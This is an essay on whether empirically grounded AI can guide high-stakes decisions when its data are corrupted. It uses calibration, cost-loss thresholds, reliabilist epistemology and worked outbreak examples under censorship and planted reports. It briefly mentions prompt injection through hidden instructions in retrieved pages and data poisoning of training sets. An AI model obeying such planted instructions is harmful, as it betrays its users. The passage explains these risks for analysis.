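# Can empirically grounded AI guide consequential decisions when its data are compromised?

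## What it means for a data-driven system to be a reliable guide

Empirically grounded AI draws its conclusions from records, text or measurements of the world rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include credit scores, weather models, chatbots and search assistants. Hospitals, lenders, employers and governments consult such systems on decisions where mistakes can do serious harm, and the advice they get depends on the data. Some of that data is false because someone wanted to deceive, and some is missing because someone removed it or people were afraid to supply it. The question is whether a system that learns from such data can still guide a serious decision.

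That question has no single yes-or-no answer, because reliability depends on more than the system itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. For decisions, it is more useful to define it narrowly, as how often a system's outputs are right for a stated kind of question in a stated environment. That rate changes with the kind of question. Leading language models can pass medical exams, for example, but the report also cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions put to them.

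Changing the environment can matter just as much. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19. Researchers checked it in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but for a new group that number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189. The model could therefore overstate the danger fourfold in one place and understate it by almost half in another. This spread can be explained without any tampering, because patients differ between hospitals, staff measure things differently, and both change over time.

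### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of data-driven system is a predictive model fitted to records. A family doctor enters a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking habits into a heart-risk score and gets the probability of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Developers built the formula from the records of earlier patients whose outcomes they knew. Bad data enter mostly while the formula is being built, as wrong entries, wrongly labelled outcomes or patients missing from the records. They can also enter when the doctor uses the score, for instance if the patient understates how much he smokes.

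A model of this kind can also learn from the way people made the records. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detects hip fractures in X-ray images. Its c-statistic, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fractured hip higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. When researchers compared fractures only with healthy hips from similar patients, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52. Nearly all of the model's apparent skill had come from facts about the patient and the hospital's routine.

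A language model learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. When someone asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe together, it answers from the patterns it picked up in training. Bad data enter through the training text and through the further training that developers use to refine the model. Neither a falsehood nor a correction published today can reach the model's stored knowledge until the next round of training.

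The third kind answers from documents it looks up when the question arrives, which is called retrieval. For example, when a driver asks whether a mountain pass is open, an assistant fetches the road authority's page, a news item and a forum post and writes a reply from them. Bengio and colleagues list retrieval among the ways to keep answers accurate and current. Bad data enter when the question is asked, through whatever the search returns. A hostile page can also contain hidden instructions that hijack the system, which security researchers call prompt injection. And since a language model usually does the reading and writing, errors in its training text can also affect the answer.

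The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its classification of attacks on AI, separating the training stage, when a model is built from data, from the deployment stage, when people use the finished model. This distinction affects how people can check the data. A hospital can audit a file of a few thousand patients before it adopts a score, but no one can read all the training text of a large language model. A user can inspect the few pages behind a retrieved answer if the system lists them, but has to do so again for each question.

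### Accuracy, calibration and reliability

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are right. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a risk score is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk will have the event. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It can also have good discrimination, meaning that it ranks cases well, while its probabilities are far off.

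Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British heart-risk models that researchers had tested on 2 million patients. The models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with c-statistics of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. A buyer who compared only the c-statistics would have chosen NICE Framingham.

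A tool can be well calibrated on average and still misstate the risk for a particular group. Suppose a clinic runs a tool on 1,000 patients, and it gives each of them a 5% risk of falling ill within a year. Fifty do fall ill, so the stated risk matches the overall frequency exactly. If the tool's output is read as a forecast that nobody will fall ill, it is also 95% accurate. But 50 of the 1,000 patients share an unusual medical history, and 20 of them fell ill, compared with 30 of the other 950. The risk was 40% in the small group, eight times the stated figure, and about 3% for everyone else.

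*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes this pattern, in which the affected patients are such a small fraction of the data that they hardly change the overall calibration error. One response is multicalibration, which requires probabilities to match frequencies within each of many subgroups. Somebody still has to choose the subgroups and have enough data on them. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) addresses the harder problem of finding miscalibrated regions that nobody listed beforehand, and notes that a model can be equally accurate in two regions while being overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. For example, a chatbot might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly about each of two countries, but state 95% confidence for one country and 65% for the other. Its average confidence would be 80%, the same as its accuracy.

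An average could hide falsified records from a single district in the same way, which is why the definition of reliability specifies the kind of question and the environment. For systems that give probabilities, "right" has to mean calibrated across cases of that kind, because a single forecast of 10% is neither right nor wrong on its own. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every possible combination of patient characteristics a utopian goal. A user therefore has to know which cases need good probabilities, and that depends on the decision.

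### Consequential decisions and the action threshold

A decision is more consequential the more is at stake, the harder it is to reverse, and the longer its errors take to show. Refusing an asylum claim or removing an organ ranks high on all three, while choosing a film ranks low. The delay in seeing errors is easy to overlook. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow learns the outcome within a day and can check a year's forecasts within a year, but fully checking a ten-year heart-risk score takes ten years, during which doctors go on using it.

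A Colorado act uses the term "consequential decision" in a narrower sense. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act defines a consequential decision as one about prices, pay or other terms that is likely to materially alter a person's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. It excludes low-stakes and routine decisions, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). It also doesn't cover a decision to evacuate a city, because it concerns decisions about individual consumers, employees and job applicants.

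How good a probability has to be follows from a simple calculation. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) sets it out for heat warnings. Protective action costs C, whether or not the heatwave comes. Without protection the heatwave causes a loss L if it comes and nothing if it does not. With a probability p that it comes:

- acting costs C
- not acting costs p × L on average

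Acting costs less, on average, than not acting when C is less than p × L, where C is the cost of acting, p is the probability of the event, and L is the damage that acting would prevent. The ratio C/L is therefore the action threshold, the probability above which acting is cheaper. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces this cost-loss model to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. The threshold depends on the user's costs and losses, so the same forecast can justify different decisions. At a 10% chance of rain, a user whose ratio is 5% should take precautions and a user whose ratio is 20% should not.

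Suppose the clinic's preventive treatment costs £100 per patient and always works, and each illness costs £1,000. Treatment is then worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 10%. Since the tool gives everyone a 5% risk, the clinic treats nobody, and 50 illnesses cost it £50,000. It would have done the same if it had known only the overall rate of illness. If the tool had picked out the 50 patients with the unusual history, the clinic would have treated them for £5,000 and paid £30,000 for the 30 illnesses among the rest, a total of £35,000. With perfect foresight, it would have treated only the 50 patients who were going to fall ill, for £5,000.

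The heat-index paper measures a forecast's value as the saving it brings over knowing only the overall rate, divided by the saving that perfect foresight would bring. By that measure, the first tool, which is 95% accurate, has no value, and the second has a third of the maximum value (£15,000 out of £45,000). The value can also be negative. If corrupted records led a tool to assign every patient a 15% risk, the clinic would treat all 1,000 at a cost of £100,000 and would be better off without the tool.

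The first tool was wrong about every patient, but its errors cost money only for the 50 whose true risk was on the other side of the threshold from its estimate. The clinic lost £300 on each of them, which is the £400 expected cost of illness minus the £100 cost of treatment. For the other 950, the difference between 5% and 3% did not change the decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares formulas for combining several probabilities into one, reaches the same result more generally, finding that a wrong probability adds cost exactly when it implies a different action from the true one. In one of its test settings, all four formulas performed equally well for a user with a ratio of 0.5, but at a ratio of 0.2 two common averaging methods cost more than necessary, for example 0.182 when the attainable minimum was 0.165.

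So calibration matters most near the probability at which the decision changes, as *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) argues from weather-dependent decisions. The threshold rule is optimal only for calibrated probabilities, but people apply it to whatever number they have. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) treats this as natural for decision-makers, since they don't know the true probabilities. This practice also lets a manipulator change a decision by changing the estimate slightly. If a precaution is taken at a probability of 10%, someone who wants to prevent it need only move the estimate from 12% to 8%.

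The ratio leaves out some of what makes a decision consequential. A choice between losing £1 and risking a loss of £10 has the same threshold as a choice between losing £1 million and risking a loss of £10 million, though an error in the second costs a million times as much. The rule is also less reassuring to someone who faces an irreversible choice once, because it minimises average cost over many decisions.

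### Kinds of compromised data

Data can mislead a system for several reasons, and only some of them involve a person who wants it to be misled.

| Kind | What happens | Example | Does an opponent adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Someone records a fact wrongly without meaning to | A nurse types a weight of 71 kg as 17 kg | No |
| Biased sampling | The way of collecting data favours some cases over others | A midday telephone survey reaches mostly retired people | No |
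| Stale data | The world changes after the data were collected | A map still shows a bridge that the council has demolished | No |
| Disinformation | Someone circulates false or misleading content in order to deceive | A party to a war publishes a staged video of an atrocity | Yes |
| Censorship | Someone with power over the circulation of content removes or blocks it | A ministry orders news sites to delete casualty figures | Yes |
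| Self-censorship | People withhold or disguise what they think because they fear the consequences | Employees praise a feared manager in a staff survey | Indirectly, through whoever they fear |
| Data poisoning | Someone corrupts data in order to change a model | A spammer uses thousands of accounts to mark his own messages as "not spam" | Yes |

Compromised data can do great damage even when no opponent has tampered with them. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a study of ovarian tumours in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other hospitals. A model fitted only to the specialist centres' patients would start from a cancer rate more than twice too high for everyone else. The same paper reports that EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated that risk in Britain and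 Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its ranking of patients showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the growing error. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that researchers have since repeatedly recalibrated EuroSCORE's successor, EuroSCORE II. The review also found that studies of machine-learning models across medicine omit calibration more often than any other measure of performance.

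Disinformation and data poisoning can use the same material but have different targets. A false article written to deceive readers is disinformation, even if a language model later trains on it by accident. NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The article is both if the writer also places it where he expects a developer to collect it, so that the model will repeat the claim. Censorship and self-censorship mostly remove evidence, so they distort the data differently than fabrication does. The authority that people fear may be an adversary of the model, even though the people who keep quiet are not, and it can punish more speech, or different speech, once it sees what still gets through.

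A past test provides weaker support for a present decision when an opponent adapts. If a hospital's mortality model overestimates risk, the hospital can refit it to recent patients, whose illnesses will not change in response. Spammers, however, change their messages when a filter blocks them. If a filter caught 99% of last year's spam, its operator has to keep testing it on new messages to know whether that figure still holds.

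## Whether a good method can be trusted in a deceptive environment

A person with good eyesight and sound reasoning can end up in a place where others have arranged things to deceive him, much like a spam filter whose opponents have changed tactics. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such a person knows and is entitled to believe. Process reliabilism, the theory closest to how engineers assess AI, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

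*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) set out the theory that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Goldman reached this conclusion by noticing that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, tend to produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. The process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also doesn't have to be able to defend the belief. Someone who learned from a good source that Lincoln was born in 1809, and has since forgotten the source, is still justified in believing it.

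Reasoning can't be expected to produce truths from false premises, so Goldman requires only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its inputs are true. He adds that the inputs must also be justified. An accountant who correctly adds up forged invoices gets the wrong total, and a language model that accurately summarises a forged document repeats its false claims. Goldman also concedes in a note that a series of slightly imperfect processes can be very unreliable as a whole. If a search assistant has a 90% chance of success at each of three steps (picking a genuine page, reading it correctly and summarising it correctly), and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time.

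In the same paper, Goldman imagines a benevolent demon who makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking becomes reliable. To avoid calling such beliefs justified, he suggests, we could judge a process only by its success in a "non-manipulated environment", where nobody has arranged the world to agree or conflict with what people believe. He wasn't sure that this was the best answer. Under this standard, a careful bank clerk who accepts excellent forged notes would also still be justified, because her method works where there are no forgers. That seems fair to her, but it is little help to anyone deciding whether to rely on her, since the bank loses the money even if she did nothing wrong.

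Another of his examples shows how deception can undermine someone's justification for trusting a reliable source without changing the source itself. Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that his memories of being seven are mostly imaginary. The memories are genuine, but Jones is not justified in still relying on them, because he is ignoring good evidence against them. A propagandist could similarly undermine readers' justification for trusting an accurate newspaper by persuading them that it is corrupt.

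### Fake barns and an unread denial

An earlier paper, Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), describes a man called Henry who is driving through the countryside with his son. Henry sees a barn in full view, has time to look at it properly, and correctly tells his son that it is a barn. But the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and Henry, who hasn't heard of them, would have taken any of them for a barn. Goldman thinks most people would say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, but would take it back once they learned about the façades. His explanation is that knowing what something is requires being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives, and the façades make a fake barn a relevant alternative. He leaves open how close the fakes have to be, and asks whether they would matter if they were all in Sweden.

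A search assistant can be in Henry's position. Suppose a user asks for a company's profits, and forgers have put 19 false versions of its annual report online next to the real one. The assistant happens to open the real one and gives the right figure. But if it can't tell the versions apart and picks one at random, it will be right only 5% of the time, so one correct answer is no reason to trust the next.

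Some philosophers think Henry does know. Ernest Sosa, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), grants him a basic kind of knowledge because he got the right answer through his own skill, by looking at a real barn with good eyes. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014), Colaço, Buckwalter, Stich and Machery found that ordinary people also tended to credit the person in such stories with knowledge, though less readily than in normal cases, and that adding more fakes made no difference.

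The two sides agree that Henry's eyesight is good at spotting barns in general and bad at it in this district. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, a method's success across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, its success in situations close to the one at hand. Someone deciding whether to rely on Henry's next report from the district needs to know the local reliability of his eyesight, whether or not Henry counts as knowing.

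Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973) describes a case in which the source itself is sound. An assassin kills a political leader. The leader's associates, afraid of a coup, announce on television that he survived and that the bullet killed a secret service man instead. But a reporter who saw the killing has already telephoned the true story to his newspaper, and Jill reads it there without having heard the denials. Everyone else has heard them and no longer knows what to believe. Harman concluded that Jill doesn't know the leader is dead, since it is implausible that she should know it only because she lacks evidence that everyone else has.

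On Goldman's 1979 theory, Jill's belief is still justified, because a belief can be justified even if gathering more evidence would have changed the believer's mind. One can also reject Harman's verdict and say that she knows. She learned of the death from an eyewitness's report, and statements she never heard played no part in forming her belief. If unheard denials could destroy knowledge, a government could stop its citizens from knowing about a massacre by issuing a denial that none of them heard. Defenders of the verdict also have to explain which unseen evidence counts. As Goldman noted in 1976, crediting Harman with the point, almost any belief would be undermined by some fact if the believer learned of it. If all such facts counted, hardly anyone would know anything.

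A language model whose training ended before the denials, or an assistant that opened only Jill's newspaper, would give the right answer for the same reason Jill does. Either would be in a better position than the assistant that got lucky among the forged reports, because the reporter was a good source and may be one again. But the answer is fragile. Wider reading, which normally makes an answer safer, would have exposed the assistant to the denials and might have led it to switch to the false story.

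### Which success rate applies

A developer who says that a model is 95% accurate has chosen a class of answers to count. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilism gives no principled way to make that choice. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that led to her belief happened once, and a success rate applies only to a type of process that can happen again. But her process belongs to many types, including seeing, judging a species by the shape of a leaf, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass. These types have very different success rates. Goldman had noticed the difficulty in 1979, when he pointed out that a type so narrow that it has only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

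Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It has to follow a general rule rather than pick the convenient type each time, it has to give plausible verdicts, and it has to rest on reliability without bringing in another standard, such as the quality of the evidence. They find that everyday categories are too broad. For instance, a quick glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't settle the matter because a single process falls under several of them. They think that letting the context decide doesn't settle it either, and they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

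The same difficulty affects a published accuracy figure. Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but only 8 of the 20 about a province where one army controls all reporting. Its accuracy is 95% on the whole test, 40% on the questions about the province and 96% on the rest. If a user asks how many civilians died in the province last week, the answer belongs to both the 95% class and the 40% class. It may also belong to a class with an even lower rate, such as answers about deaths that the army caused.

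Reliabilists have replied that their critics also face the generality problem. Bishop (2010) argues that it arises whenever someone defends a belief by citing the reliability of its source, since they must then explain why that reliability figure is the relevant one. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answers Bishop and describes a version of the problem that is specific to process reliabilism. According to *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, other replies claim either that evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified by the evidence for it, have the same problem or that reliabilists can use the evidentialists' solution. Bishop's version matters most for a user of AI, because anyone who says "I believe this because the model is 95% accurate" has to defend the choice of the class of cases behind that figure, whatever theory of justification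 they hold.

A user can look for the narrowest class of questions that share the important features of his own and include enough checked answers. This works for common medical questions in a country with good records. It works badly for the province, because an army that controls the reporting also controls most of the evidence for checking the answers.

### Computational reliabilism

Nobody can follow every step by which a large simulation or neural network reaches its result. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes essentially epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results anyway, provided that the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism, and name four sources of evidence that a simulation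 is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. They also go further than Goldman by requiring a researcher who relies on a verification procedure to be able to give reasons for thinking the procedure is itself reliable. In one of their examples, a faulty random-number generator sets the starting positions in Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, so nobody can trust the model's results. Justification therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes, and they say they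 can't tell where the chain ends.

Falsified data can defeat these checks. Validation compares a model's results with measurements, so if a health ministry has falsified both the records used to build a model and the figures used to test it, the model will pass. Robustness analysis has a similar weakness. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an influenza epidemic, one that represents individual Italians and one based on movement between populations. When two such different models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on how researchers built either one. But the two models had exactly the same starting conditions, so an error in those conditions would have affected both.

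Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He sorts the evidence for reliability into an algorithm's technical performance, its connection to established science, and its scrutiny by scientists and the public. He argues that high technical performance isn't enough, citing a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its c-statistic was 0.954 on more than 1,850 ID photographs. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still thinks that the network's output alone couldn't justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances about which the network had no information.

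This example is a problem for Durán's own view. He defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the network correctly identified criminals in most new cases, that definition would make it reliable, even though it takes no account of the law. His verdict on the network is easier to defend if its success rate would fall sharply on other photographs, and he does wonder in a footnote whether it would hold up on a larger and more varied set. Read this way, his other kinds of evidence help indicate whether a success rate will hold up in new conditions. His example of one that apparently did not is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. By his account it did well in the United States, though he adds that many of IBM's claims for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched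 the best diagnosis of local doctors.

Durán admits he has no rule for weighing one kind of evidence against another when they conflict. Others doubt that reliability is enough even where the evidence for it is good. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, groups Durán and Formanek's theory with accounts of scientific instruments, and argues that opaque AI poses a problem for the networks of trust through which scientists rely on one another's work. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) defends computational reliabilism for medicine, but concedes that reliability doesn't by itself justify acting on an algorithm's result. It can give a doctor reason to believe the result, but questions of responsibility and of the patient's wishes remain.

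### Whether sources can certify one another

If the chain of reliable processes has to end somewhere, it is tempting to let a system's sources vouch for themselves. Jonathan Vogel showed in 2000 what goes wrong. His example is Roxanne, who drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge. As Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, explains, she has never checked the gauge and has no justification for thinking it reliable or unreliable. Vogel presented the case as a problem about knowledge, but *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* notes that it carries over easily to justification. In that form the argument runs as follows:

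1. The gauge reads "full", and Roxanne believes that the tank is full. Since the gauge is in fact reliable, reliabilism counts her belief as justified.
2. She can see that the gauge reads "full". Her eyesight is reliable, so this belief is justified too.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right today. A valid deduction from justified beliefs gives a justified belief.
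4. She does the same every day for ten days and counts ten correct readings out of ten.
5. She generalises from this record and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Generalising from a consistent record is normally a reliable process.

Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that Roxanne can justifiably believe her gauge is reliable without ever comparing it with the fuel in the tank, even though a gauge stuck on "full" would have appeared perfectly accurate by the same test.

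One response is to reject the first step and require Roxanne to have some reason to trust the gauge before she uses it. But the same demand would apply to her eyesight, and then to whatever she used to check her eyesight. Reliabilists therefore accept what *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012) describes as basic knowledge, which comes from a reliable process without prior knowledge that the process is reliable. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) keeps the first step and argues that modest restrictions on Roxanne's reasoning are enough to block the conclusion. The philosopher David James Barnett argues more broadly that it is illegitimate to appeal to a questionable source on any matter, including its own reliability. If Roxanne has real grounds to doubt the gauge, she shouldn't rely on it for the fuel level either.

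An AI system would repeat her mistake if it learned from news sites and then rated those same sites by how often they matched what it had learned. Comparing the sites with one another seems better because they can at least disagree, but how much their agreement counts as evidence depends on why they agree.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a bridge has collapsed. An honest news site reports a collapse 90% of the time if it happened and 10% of the time if it didn't. If the sites are honest and make their mistakes independently, one report of a collapse raises the probability to 90%, and five out of five raise it above 99.99%. Now add a 10% chance that a single ministry controls all the sites and has ordered them to report a collapse whether or not there was one. One report then raises the probability to 83%, and five raise it only to 86%. If twenty sites out of twenty report a collapse,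 the probability falls to 68%. Twenty honest sites would all report a real collapse only about 12% of the time, so complete agreement suggests that the ministry controls them.

Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, have a reply to this. C. I. Lewis argued in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that individually unreliable witnesses can be convincing together if they independently tell the same story. If three people who have never spoken to one another give the same registration number for a getaway car, the best explanation is that they all saw it, because three invented numbers would almost certainly differ.

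The reply holds only if the witnesses are independent and each has at least some tendency to tell the truth. A report that is equally likely whether or not the event happened doesn't change the odds that it did, and neither do a hundred such reports. Agreement can't establish independence, because copied stories also agree. A user has to check for independence in other ways, such as by finding out who owns the sites, whether each had a reporter at the scene, and whether they have opposing interests. If a government and the rebels fighting it both report that a bridge is down, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among five sites with one owner. A user can also check the suspect sources against a trusted sample, which is a small set of data verified independently of them.

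### Good odds instead of knowledge

The action-threshold rule doesn't include knowledge or justification, so it may seem that a decision-maker can ignore them. A walker caught in a storm near Henry's barn wants to know how likely the building is to have a roof and doesn't care whether Henry knows it is a barn.

This makes some of the dispute unimportant, because if the probabilities are right, the decision doesn't depend on whether Henry or Jill has knowledge. But someone still has to find the right probabilities, and that raises the earlier problems again. Suppose that 99% of the things in the country that look like barns are barns, but in Henry's district only 5% are. The walker's odds depend on which group he uses, and Conee and Feldman compare the generality problem to this choice of a reference class. If he hasn't heard about the façades, he will use the national figure and walk to one.

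Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, face a related problem. They need a starting probability, called a prior, and have long disagreed about which priors are reasonable. Beddor (2026) argues in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that reliabilism can help solve this problem. We may therefore still need a theory of reliable methods even if we ask how probable a claim is instead of whether we know it.

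In the bridge example, the probability of a collapse depends heavily on the assumed chance that one ministry controls the news sites. If that chance is 10%, five matching reports make the collapse 86% probable. The same reports make it 98% probable if the chance is 1%, and 61% probable if it is 50%. Rereading the reports won't show which figure is right, because they are identical in all three cases. A haulier who should reroute his lorries whenever the risk is above 10% can ignore the difference, because all three figures are above that threshold. A government that would arrest a suspected saboteur only if it were at least 90% sure of the collapse first has to find out who controls the sites.

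## What disinformation and censorship each do to evidence

People learn from what the news reports and from what it doesn't. If a newspaper reports cholera in a town, readers have a reason to believe there is cholera there, and if it reports none but would have reported an outbreak, they have a reason to believe there isn't any. Disinformation mainly weakens the evidence readers get from reports, while censorship mainly weakens the evidence they get from silence.

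### One outbreak, reported in different ways

Suppose a health agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a disease has broken out in a district. The local press reports an outbreak with probability 0.95 if there is one and 0.05 if there isn't.

Of 10,000 such districts, 1,000 would have an outbreak, and the press would report 950 of these. It would also publish 450 mistaken reports from the other 9,000 districts. Of the 1,400 reports, 950 would be true, so a report raises the probability of an outbreak to 0.679. Only 50 of the 8,600 districts without a report would have an outbreak, so the absence of a report lowers the probability to 0.006.

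Now suppose a censor removes 80% of all reports, whether true or mistaken. That leaves 280 reports, of which 190 are true, so a district with a report still has a 0.679 probability of an outbreak. But 9,720 districts are now silent, and 810 of them have an outbreak. The probability of an outbreak in a silent district is therefore 0.083, not much lower than the 0.1 the agency started with.

Suppose instead that nobody censors anything, but someone plants invented reports in half of the silent districts. This adds 4,300 reports, 25 of which are correct by chance because the press had missed a real outbreak there. Only 975 of the 5,700 reports now come from districts with an outbreak, so a district with a report has a 0.171 probability of an outbreak. The 4,300 districts that are still silent contain 25 outbreaks, so a silent district has a 0.006 probability of one, the same as with clean data.

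| Data | Probability of an outbreak after a report | Probability of an outbreak after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.679 | 0.006 |
| 80% of reports censored | 0.679 | 0.083 |
| Reports planted in half of the silent districts | 0.171 | 0.006 |

As in the bridge example, the strength of a report as evidence depends on how much more likely the report is if the event happened than if it didn't. With clean data, a report is 19 times as likely with an outbreak as without one (0.95 against 0.05). The censor cuts both figures to a fifth, 0.19 and 0.01, so the ratio is still 19. Planting reports raises the original figures to 0.975 and 0.525, so a report is less than twice as likely with an outbreak as without one.

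This separation holds only because the censor and the planter act without regard to the truth. If the censor removed 80% of the true reports and left all the mistaken ones, a report would imply a probability of only 0.297, and silence a probability of 0.087. Censorship that targets the truth therefore weakens both reports and silence as evidence.

### What the errors cost

Suppose an outbreak causes a loss of 100 in a district if the agency does nothing, and acting prevents the whole loss. The action threshold is then 0.04 if acting costs 4, and 0.30 if acting costs 30.

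The cheaper action costs 4 per district. With clean data, the agency takes it in the 1,400 districts with a report and misses 50 outbreaks, at an average cost of 1.06 per district. If the agency ignored the data, it would act everywhere, at an average cost of 4, because the 10% chance of an outbreak is above the threshold for acting. Under censorship, a system that still interprets the absence of a report as it learned to from clean data acts in only 280 districts and misses 810 outbreaks. Its average cost is 8.21, about twice the cost of ignoring the data.

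With the expensive action, an agency that ignored the data would never act and would lose an average of 10 per district. Clean data would reduce the average loss to 4.70. A system that did not account for the planted reports would act in 5,700 districts, most of which did not need it, and the average loss would rise to 17.35.

| | Acting costs 4 | Acting costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the data | 4.00 | 10.00 |
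| Clean data | 1.06 | 4.70 |
| Censored data, system unaware | 8.21 | 8.94 |
| Censored data, system aware | 4.00 | 8.94 |
| Planted reports, system unaware | 2.53 | 17.35 |
| Planted reports, system aware | 2.53 | 10.00 |

In the other two combinations, the compromised data are still better than no data, even for a system that doesn't account for the tampering. When acting costs 4, the planted reports cause thousands of unnecessary precautions, but each costs little, and the system misses only 25 outbreaks. Its cost is 2.53. When acting costs 30, the censored data produce few alarms, but most are real. The system misses 810 of the 1,000 outbreaks, while an agency that ignored the data would have missed them all. The system's cost is 8.94.

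In this example, censorship is more dangerous when a precaution is cheap, because a cheap precaution is worth taking unless a lack of reports gives good evidence that it is unnecessary. Disinformation is more dangerous when the precaution is expensive, because it is then worth taking only if reports give good evidence of danger.

A system that knows the type and rate of tampering never does worse than one that ignores the data, because it can always ignore them too. But this knowledge doesn't restore the lost information. When acting costs 30, an agency that knows about the planted reports stops responding to any report, even a true one. A government could therefore get a real outbreak ignored by planting many false reports of other outbreaks, without deleting any true ones.

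One authority might also do both. If it censors 80% of reports and then plants false reports in half of the silent districts, the probability is 11.6% after a report and 8.3% after silence. Both are so close to the original 10% that the data are worthless at either cost.

### When nobody knows the censorship rate

The agency may know that censors are at work but not how many reports they remove. The probability after silence is 0.006 if they remove none and 0.092 if they remove 90%. It reaches the cheap action's threshold of 0.04 when they remove about a third. Below that rate the agency should trust silence, and above it the agency should take the cheap action everywhere. The removal rate doesn't change whether silence justifies the expensive action, because even if the censors removed every report, silence would leave the probability at its original 0.10, far below the threshold of 0.30.

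Counting reports can help estimate the rate of censorship. The agency expects 1,400 reports from 10,000 districts, and mistakes alone would produce 500 even if the disease had disappeared. If only 280 appear, someone is probably removing them. But 700 reports could mean either that censors removed half of them or that only 2.2% of districts have an outbreak. The probability of an outbreak in a district with no report would be 0.056 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, and the agency can't tell from the count which case is true.

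The agency could average over the possible rates, but the result depends on which ones it considers. If it treats every rate from 0 to 90% as equally likely, the probability given silence is 0.052 and it should act. If it rules out rates above 50%, the probability falls to 0.032 and it shouldn't. A cautious agency might act everywhere and accept a known loss of 4, since the loss from trusting silence could be anywhere from 1.06 to 9.11. Statisticians can also calculate bounds on the answer without choosing a rate.

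A trusted sample would help more. If the agency sent its own doctors to 200 randomly chosen silent districts, they would find, on average, about one outbreak if there were no censorship and about 17 if censors were removing 80% of reports.

### The argument from silence

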